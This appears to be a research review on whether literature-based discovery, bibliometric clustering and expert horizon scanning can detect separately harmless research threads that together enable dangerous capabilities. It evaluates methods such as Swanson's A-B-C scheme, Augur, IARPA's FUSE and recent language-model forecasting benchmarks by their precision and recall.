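# Can text mining and horizon scanning detect research that becomes dangerous in combination?

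## What does it mean for research threads to converge on a dangerous capability?

Research threads converge when they come together to make possible something that none of them makes possible alone. A thread is a line of related work that can be followed through papers, code or products over time. Most convergence is welcome, and much everyday technology came from it, but it could also produce a hazardous capability, meaning an ability of an AI system, or of people using one, that could cause large-scale harm. Candidates include AI-assisted biological design and autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. If the parts of such a capability lie in the open literature for years before anyone joins them, somebody could in principle notice early. Researchers have tried to detect convergence early with publication statistics,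 software that processes papers in bulk, and panels of experts.

Ride-hailing is a harmless example of convergence. A phone app pairs a traveller with a nearby driver who uses their own car, shows the car approaching on a map, calculates the fare from distance and time, and charges a card on file. This requires satellite positioning, digital maps, smartphones and mobile payment, none of which was developed for taxis. People had long imagined such services, but nobody had made them work on a large scale, according to the National Academies' *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016), a US study of the new transport companies. Ride-hailing grew quickly once the necessary technologies existed. By June 2015, Uber and Lyft together had about 80% as many drivers as the whole American taxi and limousine trade, though most Uber and Lyft drivers worked part-time.

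Even in hindsight, it is hard to say what the parts were. The National Academies credit the new services to accurate positioning data, payment through apps, remote locking of vehicles, and the ability to manage very large, constantly changing data sets. That list omits maps, but the World Economic Forum's *Are we ready for the geomobile revolution?* (2015) attributes the whole wave of location-based apps to digital mapping. Ride-hailing also needed a critical mass of users to succeed, which no research thread supplies.

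A thread can also contain other threads. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Structural Forces* traces the smartphone, treated here as a single ingredient, to decades of work on electronics, antennas, materials, batteries, telecommunications networks and user interfaces. Anyone searching for convergence has to choose how finely to divide the literature, and a division that suits one capability may hide another.

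### Four things a detector might look for

A detector here is any procedure, human or automatic, that flags some items out of many. People who talk about detecting dangerous research often have different targets in mind, and some are much harder to detect than others.

The easiest case to describe is a single paper with dangerous content. The paper contains more or less everything a reader needs to judge the danger. Dual-use screening, the search for life-science research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm, mostly works at this level.

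Identifying a fast-growing topic takes more data but not much more thought, since it only requires counting. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, calls a biomedical topic a champion if its yearly number of records triples within three years and reaches at least 100. About one in 70 tracked topics meets both conditions. Gracia acknowledges that the rule measures only growth in the literature, so a fad that people write about a lot can qualify.

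Another possible target is a new link between two topics. One group of articles shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and nobody has yet written that A may affect C. Literature-based discovery is text mining that proposes such links.

The target that matters for convergence on a hazardous capability is a set of threads that jointly enable harm. Suppose an analyst around 2000 had wanted to foresee ride-hailing. A search for fast-growing topics would probably have found mobile phones, but not taxis. A search for new links might have found positioning and phones, a pair with many other uses. To foresee ride-hailing, the analyst would have had to pick out four threads at once and recognize what they made possible together.

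Dangerous combinations are hard to find partly because there are so many possible combinations to check. Among 1,000 topics there are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and more than 41 billion groups of four. Almost all of these groups are meaningless, and nobody can inspect them one by one. A program could shorten the list by keeping only topics that already cite each other or share vocabulary, but it would discard the surprising combinations, whose topics have had no connection so far.

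A set of research threads can also be dangerous as a whole even if each thread, and each pair of threads, is innocuous. Recognising such a set requires a judgement about what the threads would do together, and none of the papers need contain that judgement. The same threads can also lead to different outcomes. The World Economic Forum article lists Amazon and Domino's Pizza alongside Uber and Lyft as companies for which location data is central, so an analyst who had picked the right threads could still have predicted faster pizza delivery instead of ride-hailing. If one thread is missing, the rest may have no effect for years.

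Institutions mostly review research one item at a time, such as a proposal sent to a funder or a manuscript sent to a journal. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how attempts to manage sensitive life-science knowledge set up key points for deciding whether individual research projects should go ahead or be shared. If the danger lies in combining a project with three others, in other departments and perhaps not yet begun, a careful reviewer will pass all four, and each decision will be reasonable on the evidence available.

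Item-by-item review can also overstate danger. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* criticises the emphasis on discrete "pieces" of research for neglecting the complexity of innovation and the many intangible barriers between any single piece and its misuse. A piece that looks alarming may therefore be of little use to anyone. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* says there is too little information for convincing risk-benefit assessments of either single experiments or whole lines of research. If so, reviewing threads instead of individual papers does not solve the problem by itself.

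Reviewers also tend to check only some of the channels and fields where the parts may appear. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2017) found that much of the policy at the time focused on formal publication, although scientific information also travels through conferences, preprints, patents and informal talk. In the workshops behind the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026), Kavita Berger of the Academies' staff said that existing frameworks focus mainly on genetically modified organisms, pathogens or toxins, while the life sciences are converging with computer science and AI. A biosecurity reviewer may therefore never see a paper from a computer science department. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* concludes that the health field can't handle such risks alone and needs other disciplines to help analyse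 them.

### The compilation rule

US secrecy law has long had to deal with harmless items that become sensitive when combined. The White House's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compiled information "reveals an additional association or relationship". That association must itself meet the standards for classification and be "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information". This is very close to the idea of convergence, because the sensitive information is a relation among the items that no single item contains.

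The rule is narrower than its wording may suggest. The order applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and it forbids officials to classify basic research not clearly related to national security. Most of the open scientific literature therefore falls outside it. The order remains in force. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) cites it as governing how agencies handle classified information, including on AI systems, and the Department of Defense's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* warns staff that unclassified data may become classified when aggregated. The wording on compilations predates the 2009 order. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same text from the preceding order and reports that Navy classifiers were told to consider the rule because of the volume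 of data the service sent and stored.

One court case on the idea concerned something very like a bibliographic database. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, asked the Defense Department for its Technical Abstract Bulletins, biweekly indexes of research reports. No single entry was classified, but the department refused, arguing that a reader with all the entries could infer the direction of American weapons research. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the Third Circuit accepted the theory and compared the entries to a jigsaw puzzle whose picture one can guess with some pieces missing. The judges thought harmless entries might do harm together through the dates and order of the reports, the number of entries, or the inferences a knowledgeable reader might draw from the presence of reports on related topics. They were very reluctant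 to say how many entries would make the picture "guessable" and left that to the department's expertise.

The judges nonetheless sent the case back to the lower court over a factual dispute. The department's witness implied that about 74% of 12,334 entries for 1983 included an abstract, while the opposing expert had examined four issues and said that very few did. The majority wanted to know how much information each entry contained before accepting that the compilation was dangerous. The dissenting judge thought this was irrelevant because the court had already agreed that a compilation of titles alone could reveal sensitive information. The same disagreement applies to text mining, because a method that uses only titles has much less to infer from than one that uses abstracts or full papers.

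Not all specialists accept the rule. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published in essentially the same form as an article in 1992, argues that if every item is open, an adversary can collect the items and make the same compilation. The US Atomic Energy Commission took the same position in a 1958 bulletin. On this view, if the compilation really is secret, releasing one of its key items was a mistake. The chapter makes an exception for compilations to which the compiler adds expert judgement, such as a critical review of a scientific field. A township map compiled from public land records does not qualify, because a clerk could make it.

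This seems a strong argument about secrecy, because restricting an index leaves its entries open. It helps much less with research, because the proposed remedy is to hold back the key piece, and someone has to know in advance which piece that is. According to the chapter, classifiers should assume a highly qualified reader who already knows all the related open information. That is hard to apply to a paper when the work it would combine with may not exist yet. The point about expert judgement still applies to research, though. A working detector would add the insight that makes a collection of open papers sensitive, which affects who should see its output.

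The old worry that documents can reveal sensitive information when combined now extends to bulk reading by machine. In a discussion of large language models, DefenseScoop (2024) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that someone could combine seemingly unclassified material, such as maintenance manuals, to reveal more than the department wanted.

### The methods and how to score them

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and authorship, is well suited to finding growing topics. Text mining automatically extracts patterns from large collections of text, and can find possible links as well as track vocabulary. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later, usually by expert panels. Panels are slow and read selectively, but they can ask directly what a set of research threads would make possible.

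The same four measures apply to any of these methods, as long as someone can eventually say which candidates truly had the property sought. A harmless forecast shows how they work. Gracia cites a study by Khanbayov and Kurban, who fixed four criteria for emerging research topics on data from 2017 to 2021 and then tested them on 2023 to 2025. They reported a precision of 27%, a recall of 63% and a base rate of 13.5%. Scaled to 1,000 topics and rounded, those percentages give these counts:

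| | Topic emerged | Topic did not emerge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 230 | 315 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 635 | 685 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- Base rate is the share of all candidates that truly have the property: 135 / 1,000 = 13.5%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that truly have it: 85 / (85 + 230) = 27%.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of items with the property that the method flags: 85 / (85 + 50) = 63%.
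- Specificity is the share of items without the property that the method leaves unflagged: 635 / (635 + 230) = 73%.

The forecast found most of the topics that emerged, but nearly three in four of its flags were wrong. They were still right twice as often as random picks would have been, since only 13.5% of the topics emerged. Overall accuracy would be a misleading score. The forecast classified 720 of the 1,000 topics correctly, while a method that flagged nothing would have classified 865 correctly without finding any of the topics that emerged.

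The base rate depends on the pool of candidates, and the choice of pool can make a method look far better than it is. Gracia's detector picked 20 topics a year for six years, and 85 of those 120 picks were topics that became champions. Random picks from all tracked topics would have yielded 1.8, and random picks from the narrower pool that the detector selects from would have yielded 26.7. The detector therefore did 47 times better than chance by the first comparison and about three times better by the second, stricter one, which Gracia uses. The outcomes were also known while the detector was being developed, so the 85 may overstate its performance. The base rate for dangerous combinations is presumably far lower than in either pool, which lowers precision even when recall and specificity are good.

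Warnings of harm are also harder to score than forecasts of growth. Anyone can check three years later whether a topic grew, but if a warning leads people to prevent a harm, there is no event to check. A table like the one above would probably count that correct warning as a false alarm. Maria Espona, co-chair of the planning committee for the National Academies' biotechnology workshops, said of biothreat reduction in general that when it works, nothing happens, and the people doing it can't prove that their work was the reason.

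## Can text mining connect findings that no single paper joins?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. He got the idea by comparing the titles of published articles, without doing any experiments. Some articles reported that Raynaud's patients tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily, and others reported that an ingredient of fish oil reduces both. The two groups of articles did not mention or cite each other, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019). Swanson called such material "undiscovered public knowledge" because all the pieces have been published but nobody has connected them.

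Literature-based discovery grew out of this case, which is a small and harmless version of the problem with dangerous combinations.

### The A-B-C scheme

Swanson's reasoning ran from A to C by way of a shared B. In the open form of the search, the searcher knows only A. *EpiphaNet*, a description of a later discovery tool, retraces how this went for Raynaud's disease:

1. Start from A, the disease. A search for Raynaud's found a few reports of raised blood viscosity and of red blood cells that deform less easily than normal.
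2. Choose B. Those reports suggested looking at blood factors in general.
3. Search the literature on B, leaving out titles that mention A. This turned up articles showing that dietary fish oil lowers viscosity and makes red cells more flexible.
4. Take fish oil as C, and propose the link between A and C that nobody has published.

The letters give the order of the search, not of cause and effect. Some authors reverse them.

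In the closed form, the searcher names both A and C and looks for B terms that connect them. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes this process for migraine and magnesium, another of Swanson's pairs. The searcher collects titles on each subject, lists the terms that occur in both collections, and has an expert review the list. A few papers on both subjects may already exist, as long as they are not widely known. Swanson reported eleven neglected connections between migraine and magnesium. He also applied the approach to other subjects, including, in 2001, viruses that could be used as weapons.

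The closed form is useful to someone who already suspects a particular combination, but someone who doesn't know what to look for needs the open form, where the number of candidates grows very fast. If a disease has 100 plausible B terms and each leads to 100 others, there are 10,000 paths to consider.

Many of these paths are worthless because the two literatures share ordinary vocabulary. Nearly every medical article mentions a drug or a treatment, so those words link even unrelated literatures. Arrowsmith, a program by Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, removes such words with a hand-made stop list, which had nearly 9,500 entries by 2006. It also applies a frequency cutoff and lets the user restrict the search to a category such as dietary factors. Thilakaratne and colleagues point out that a narrow category may exclude valid links and a broad one admits noise, so the result depends a lot on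 the user's experience.

The A-B-C scheme also links only two concepts at a time. Some systems allow several B terms between A and C, but the result is still a path from one concept to another. The scheme can't represent a case like ride-hailing, which needed all four of its threads at once.

### The clinical trial

A double-blind trial tested Swanson's suggestion within a few years. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) at Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or a placebo of olive oil. All the patients took olive oil for the last five weeks. The researchers examined them at the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks. They measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, in room air and in water as cold as 10°C, and timed the onset of an attack with a stopwatch.

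In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another underlying disease, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies one. Among the 11 primary patients who took fish oil and had an attack in the first test, five had none at the 6- or 12-week visit, compared with one of nine who took olive oil.

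Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, took the trial as support for the general idea. That seems fair, but the support is modest. The trial was small, and its two main comparisons only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04 and p = 0.05). The reported outcomes, attacks and finger blood pressure, support a link between fish oil and the disease but do not show that blood viscosity explains it.

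It is also unclear how much the literature search contributed. The trial's abstract does not mention Swanson and gives its own rationale, that omega-3 fatty acids improve the response of blood vessels to a shortage of blood. Perhaps medical researchers would have tried fish oil at about the same time anyway. If so, the search was right but gave little of the advance notice that a warning system is meant to provide.

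Swanson also chose where to start without an algorithm. In a critique of how the field evaluates its methods, *Literature-based discovery* (Moreau, 2023) notes that he had both Raynaud's and migraine himself.

### Ranking the candidates and testing the ranking

Even after filtering, an open search usually leaves more candidates than anyone can read, so programs rank them. One of the oldest measures is the linking term count, the number of different B terms that connect A to C. Fish oil and Raynaud's disease would score three, because they are connected by blood viscosity, platelet clumping and red-cell deformability. A food connected to the disease by only one of these would score one and rank lower. Henry and colleagues (2021), in *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes of Cardiac Arrest*, describe the count as among the best-performing measures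 despite its age. Other measures use term frequency, statistical association, or a concept's position in a network. Thilakaratne and colleagues, who reviewed 176 papers, warn that most methods for shortening the list rank candidates by similarity, which mainly yields incremental discoveries.

The most common way to test a program is to have it replicate an old discovery. The tester gives it only literature from before 1986 and checks how high it ranks fish oil. This test is easy to pass because the tester already knows the answer and can adjust the program until it appears. Some researchers have used only the 65 articles that Swanson cited, so he had already done most of the selection for them. Success on one case also may not carry over to another. Arrowsmith reproduced some of Swanson's discoveries but failed to recover the links in another, between the amino acid arginine and a growth-related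 hormone. Moreau complains that the field is "built on sand" and has relied on the same handful of cases for three decades.

Time-sliced evaluation is a better test. The tester picks a cut-off date, gives the program only papers from before it, and collects the program's predicted links. A prediction counts as correct if the two concepts first appear together in a paper published after the cut-off. The tester can repeat this for many starting concepts (one study used 100) and doesn't need to know the answers in advance, which allows fair comparisons between programs.

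Time slicing still overstates a method's performance, because it counts pairs of terms that later appear together, whether or not they represent a discovery. Alzheimer's disease and "elderly" count as a valid pair, for example. Moreau argues that the vast majority of later co-occurrences are meaningless or uninformative, and that the proportion of true discoveries among them is unknown and probably low. A program can therefore score well by predicting that common terms will eventually appear together.

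Time slicing can also err in the other direction. Crichton and colleagues (2020) observe in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* that it cannot separate a wrong prediction from a new one. If nobody has published the link yet, the prediction counts as a failure whether or not it is good. The precision from such a test is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on how often a method finds something real.

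Expert inspection doesn't fully solve this. Moreau recalls that researchers studied three of their apparent discoveries in detail and published them, but a later letter to the journal showed that none was a discovery.

### Materials, drugs and AI concepts

Later methods do not use an explicit list of B terms. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained a standard language-processing algorithm, Word2vec, on about 3.3 million abstracts. The algorithm turned each word into a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. The researchers then looked for materials whose numbers were close to those of "thermoelectric" (able to convert heat into electricity) but which had never appeared in an abstract with that word. Connecting terms still play a role in a sense,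 since one material ranked highly because of words such as "band gap" and "optoelectronic".

For a time-sliced test, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate versions of their model on the literature before each of 18 cut-off years, from 2001 to 2018, and took the top 50 materials from each. On average, these were eight times more likely than a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were only three times more likely than a random material with a non-zero band gap, an electronic property that most good thermoelectrics have. The second figure is more informative because a chemist could have excluded materials with no band gap without text mining. Gracia compares a detector with chance among its own candidates for the same reason.

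One of the top five from before 2009 is among the best thermoelectrics known today, and researchers first reported it in 2012. Two others took eight or nine years to attract attention. The last two contain expensive or toxic elements, and nobody had studied them by the time of the paper.

This study is unusually convincing because it checked its predictions against physical calculations as well as later papers. The top ten candidates for which calculations existed had an average computed power factor, a measure of thermoelectric performance, 3.6 times that of all candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. At least for this property, the text contained information about the materials themselves, as well as about what researchers were likely to try next.

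Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, take the opposite approach and predict what researchers will try. Their model is a network that links papers to their authors and to the materials and properties they mention. A random walk starts at a property, moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to an author or material in that paper, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. If walks from "ferroelectric" often reach a certain compound, scientists who know about the property are probably closely connected to scientists who know about the compound, and one of them is likely to try the combination.

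This worked better than text alone. In a replication of the materials study's set-up with a 2001 cut-off, precision roughly doubled on average across three properties. Precision was 43% higher for matching about 4,000 approved drugs to 100 diseases. For COVID-19, 36–38% of the model's picks entered a clinical trial within 12 months, compared with 10% of a text-only model's. Drugs enter trials because experts think they are worth testing, and many then fail, so these figures measure how well the model predicts what experts will do.

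That is useful for predicting what a community will do soon. But the walker rarely crosses between fields that have no scientists in common, so the method is weakest for combinations that would surprise everyone. Sourati and Evans can also run the model in reverse to find promising links that scientists are unlikely to think of. They call these links "alien" hypotheses and report that the hypotheses outperform published discoveries. A time-sliced test would be of little use here, because the model selects these links for being unlikely to appear in papers soon.

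Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, set up a similar test for AI research. They extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 papers and linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract. The task was to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by the likelihood that a paper would link them one, three or five years later. Only about 1–3% of the pairs became linked.

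The best methods reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen pair that later became linked had a 93% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. For pairs that at least three later papers joined, the AUC was above 0.99, a result that Krenn and colleagues describe as almost deterministic and cannot yet explain.

The methods would be less useful in practice than these scores suggest. A method with an AUC of 0.93 could have, for example, a recall and a specificity of 85% each. If 2% of the 10 million pairs become linked, it would flag about 1.6 million pairs, nine in ten of them wrongly. A simple popularity score, which adds up the links each concept already has, also beat some of the machine-learning methods. The most connected concepts included "neural network" but also "real world" and "experimental result", which are not research topics.

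Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a link does not show whether it will be important or have impact, and that the most predictable links may be the least surprising. They also note that their network reduces every abstract to pairs of concepts. A structure that kept larger groups of concepts together might predict better, but would probably need much more computation.

### Language models as finders of links

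A language model can read a batch of papers and propose an idea without a list of linking terms. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 test such proposals against later work.

The task closest to convergence comes from *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers. Given one paper, a system ranks all earlier papers by how often it predicts later work will draw heavily on both. The best system, an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours devising and testing ranking strategies, reached an R-precision of 0.19, so if 20 papers were later combined with the given one, about four of the system's top 20 would be right. An agent based on GPT-5 scored 0.17 on a sample of cases, while a simple measure of text similarity scored 0.16.

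Another task in the benchmark gives a model the most influential references of a real later paper and has it write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5's attempts averaged 5.64 on a 10-point scale of similarity to the real paper, and 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature. A randomly chosen reference from the real paper scored 4.31. So even when given the key references, the models were only moderately good at predicting what researchers would produce from them. When Ajith and colleagues had their system generate a full year of imaginary papers, the papers were less varied than real ones and grew more similar to the system's earlier output.

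Other studies report much higher success rates, partly because their criteria are looser. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system that updates its picture of the literature step by step and then proposes hypotheses. On 36 of 50 machine-learning topics (72%), at least one hypothesis matched a later paper, compared with 30% of topics when a model was asked once, without the updating. Because one match was enough for a topic to count, 72% is not the share of hypotheses that were right. The system cost about $3 per topic, so running it on thousands of topics would be affordable.

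Li, Tang and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. Their systems read the recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and made five forecasts for roughly the next three months. With the best prompting method, one model had at least one match in 95% of cases, but only 55% of its individual forecasts earned credit. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 76% and 30%.

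The winning model was smaller than GPT-4.1, and its forecasts were rated considerably broader in a separate assessment made without seeing the later papers. Across the models in that assessment, the most general forecasts matched a later paper about twice as often as the most specific ones (41% against 21%). Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the winner's lead came from vagueness. A language model did the matching, and in an earlier study human annotators had agreed with each other only slightly better than chance.

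Unlike older methods, a language model may have been trained on the "future" papers it is asked to predict, in which case it is recalling and not forecasting. Li and colleagues could not rule this out, although Ajith and colleagues found that it made little difference to their abstract-writing scores. A clean test would record the forecasts before the papers exist. Newer models have overtaken most of those in these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems could do, but better models would not by themselves make the scoring more reliable. *BioDisco* (2025), a hypothesis generator for biomedicine, supplements its test on later discoveries with the judgement of nine researchers, which is slower but can take into account whether an idea is any good.

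### What a high rank means

These methods usually produce a ranked list of plausible links. A high rank means that two concepts have a lot in common or that somebody will probably write about them together, but not necessarily that the link is true. *SKiM-GPT*, a 2025 system, adds a language model to an A-B-C search because earlier methods found statistical associations but had no structured way to check whether they supported the hypothesis.

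Counting shared terms does not distinguish help from harm. A food that made blood more viscous would share the same B terms with Raynaud's disease as fish oil does, so it would get the same score. Swanson could tell the difference because he read what the articles reported. Some programs extract statements of the form "X reduces Y", which recovers the direction of an effect, but judging a danger requires knowing much more than the direction.

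Most of the methods don't account for feasibility either. The materials ranking put a compound containing toxic mercury in its top five because the method didn't consider toxicity, price or how hard a material is to make. Thilakaratne and colleagues list feasibility among the things users could score when they turn a link into a hypothesis, but they found that the field rarely involves users in its evaluations. Sebastian and Smalheiser (2023), in *Emerging areas in literature-based discovery*, write that future systems must be able to weigh the merits of bridging one gap in the literature against another, but they mean gaps worth closing. An analyst looking for hazards would need the same links ranked by what each would allow someone to do and how hard it would be, and none of the methods described here produces that ranking.

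## Can publication data show which fields are merging and about to grow?

Literature-based discovery finds possible links that nobody has published. Other methods track which papers researchers cite, which topics appear together in their papers, and how much they publish on each topic, with little use of what the papers claim. If two fields are merging, these patterns may change before the combined field has a name.

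A merger between fields can be very easy to see in hindsight, but it is much harder to see in advance. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted the topics of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. One of the five, the computer vision conference CVPR, had no papers on large language models before 2020. In 2025 it had about 70 papers on models that combine vision with language, more than it had on any other topic in any single year.

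### How papers become clusters

Before measuring whether a topic is growing, an analyst has to decide which papers belong to it. Keywords can miss papers because different communities use different words for the same thing, and a new topic may not have a keyword yet. Many analysts therefore use research clusters, which are sets of papers that an algorithm groups because they cite or resemble one another. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, trace the idea to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn recommended using citations, among other things, to find scientific communities, and expected each to have perhaps a hundred members.

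The algorithm treats each paper as a point and each citation as a line between two points. It looks for a way to divide the papers into groups with many more lines inside them than expected by chance. Modularity measures this excess. Suppose 200 papers on beekeeping mostly cite each other, 200 papers on greenhouse heating do the same, and only five citations run between the two sets. Grouping the papers by topic then gives a much higher modularity than mixing the topics in each group. A paper about keeping bees in heated greenhouses would cite both sets, but the algorithm would have to put it in one of them.

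Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe how they did this for an early version of Georgetown University's Map of Science, a public tool that sorts the world's research literature into clusters:

1. They took about 55 million articles that cited at least one other article and had at least one citation themselves. About 1.4 billion citation links joined these articles.
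2. They ran the algorithm at 20 settings, which produce larger or smaller clusters, and kept the setting that came closest to an average of several hundred articles. This produced 224,000 clusters, the smallest with two articles and the largest with more than 20,000.
3. They dissolved all clusters with fewer than 50 articles, which were noisy and unstable, and moved their articles to the remaining clusters with which they had the most citation links.
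4. They added articles left out of the first step in the same way, and ended with 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million articles.

The analysts chose the average cluster size, so what counted as one field depended partly on their choice. Dissolving the smallest clusters also removes some of the places where a new combination might first appear.

The borders between clusters are also unclear. A review article usually covers one coherent subject, yet in Rahkovsky and colleagues' tests only about 24% of the references in review articles fell in the same cluster as the review. In *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs*, Salatino, Mannocci and Osborne (2021) say the main drawback of citation-based methods is that they assign each paper only one topic, although few papers are about only one thing. This is a particular problem for detecting convergence,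 because papers that join two lines of research are the hardest to fit under a single topic.

The Map of Science now belongs to Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying data, the clusters have reflected similar titles and abstracts as well as citations since December 2025, so two papers can share a cluster without citing each other. ETO last calculated the Map's nearly 92,000 clusters from scratch in 2025. Until it does so again, each new paper joins the cluster it cites most.

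This makes the Map a poor tool for watching fields merge. If 40 papers on bees in greenhouses came out next year, some would go to the beekeeping cluster and the others to greenhouse heating. Both clusters would grow slightly and no new one would appear. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map warns that the Map shows research at a single point in time and does not capture branching or merging. The Map does measure how strongly clusters are connected, but it doesn't show how a research area has evolved.

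Fields can also change a great deal before new clusters form. Klavans and colleagues give the example of graphene, a form of carbon that researchers learned to make in quantity in 2004. Several clusters of graphite researchers could use the discovery quickly, and many others moved from carbon nanotubes and other subjects in the following years. New clusters on applications such as batteries formed later.

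### Augur and the ancestors of a topic

Augur, a method developed at the Open University in Britain, looks for merging more directly. Salatino (2018), in *Early Detection of Research Trends*, first studied what happened before new topics, such as cloud computing and deep learning, appeared in computer science. Existing topics related to the new one, which Salatino calls its ancestors, had been increasing their "pace of collaboration" more than topics in a control group. Collaboration here means that topics appear together in the same papers.

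In this invented example, nobody has yet thought of a phone app that identifies birds by their song, and the number of papers on each existing topic is constant. The table shows how many papers a year mention both topics in each pair.

| Pair of topics | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsong and sound recognition | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Birdsong and smartphones | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Sound recognition and smartphones | 10 | 17 | 40 |
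| Sound recognition and concert halls | 60 | 61 | 59 |

The last pair has by far the strongest link, but that link is not changing. The other three links are all getting stronger, and they connect three topics in a triangle. A method like Augur would identify birdsong, sound recognition and smartphones as possible ancestors of a new topic. It could not predict what the topic will be, because the same three ancestors might lead to a phone that removes birdsong from calls.

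The real Augur takes as input five such networks of topics across computer science, one for each of five consecutive years. The networks also contain the total number of papers on each topic. These totals matter because two growing topics will appear together more often even if they are no more closely connected.

Real networks are also far more tangled than this one. A standard algorithm that merges overlapping triangles into communities put 1,124 topics into one community for the year 2000, which is useless as a warning. Salatino compares the network to an island where higher ground means a faster pace of collaboration. Raising the sea level separates the hills but drowns the lower ones. Augur's algorithm looks for individual peaks, so it can find a small hill near a big one.

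To test Augur, Salatino and colleagues collected 1,408 topics that had emerged in computer science between 2000 and 2011 and gave each a list of ancestors. They then checked whether the groups of topics that Augur found in earlier years matched those lists. Gracia explains that a topic counted as new once it reached five publications, and that it had to do so within two years of the forecast. The results for six of the eleven forecast years were:

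| Forecast year | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 86% | 76% |
| 2002 | 82% | 80% |
| 2005 | 71% | 66% |
| 2007 | 28% | 44% |
| 2008 | 15% | 33% |
| 2009 | 9% | 76% |

The early scores are impressive. None of the four other clustering algorithms tested on the same task had a recall above 11%. One reached 96% precision in 2000 but found only 1% of the new topics. However, the matching was fairly generous, because one group could match several new topics and vice versa.

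Gracia reports that Augur's developers blame the later decline on topics that had not yet emerged when they compiled the list. This probably explains much of the fall in precision, because a correct prediction counts as a false alarm until its topic emerges. It doesn't obviously explain why recall fell to 33% in 2008, since recall is calculated only from topics that did emerge.

Augur is better suited than most methods to a search for convergence because it can flag several topics at once. But those topics must already have appeared together in print, increasingly often, over several years. A single project that combines them for the first time leaves no such record. Augur also works only with topics already in its vocabulary, a catalogue of computer science.

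A simpler possible sign of merging is an unusual mix of references. Earlier research found that papers with a few unusual pairs of journals among otherwise conventional references were more likely to become highly cited. When Klavans and colleagues repeated that work, most of the effect came from a small number of extremely influential journals. Gracia averaged a similar measure over all the papers on a topic and found that it predicted growth no better than chance among the candidates tested. Gracia's version was only an approximation, and the original measure was not designed to predict new topics. Still, these results offer little evidence that unusual combinations reliably predict growth.

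### A minimum standard from US intelligence

Most forecasters address the simpler question of whether a topic will grow. The largest effort was probably FUSE, a research programme run from 2011 to 2017 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It aimed to give two to five years' warning of emerging technologies, using papers and patents in English and Chinese.

Klavans and colleagues, one of whom was the programme's founding manager, write that its main difficulty was finding a defensible way to measure success. Growth rates are unreliable for small topics, where a few extra papers make a large difference. Any threshold for "emerging" separates nearly identical topics. Information from the future also leaked into the teams' training data.

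After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a rule of thumb: at least 33% of the terms at the top of a system's list should become prominent (precision), and the list should contain at least 50% of all the terms that do (recall). In the preprint of their paper, Klavans and colleagues describe this as the least that would be of value to an analyst. In the published version, they say that forecasts of a major storm three days ahead have about the same error rates.

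Weather forecasters combine the two kinds of error in a single number, the critical success index:

CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of correct flags, FP (false positives) the number of false alarms, and FN (false negatives) the number of misses. Suppose 100 topics are going to grow. A system with 50% recall and 33% precision correctly flags 50 of them, raises about 100 false alarms, and misses the other 50. Its index is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%, which became the threshold.

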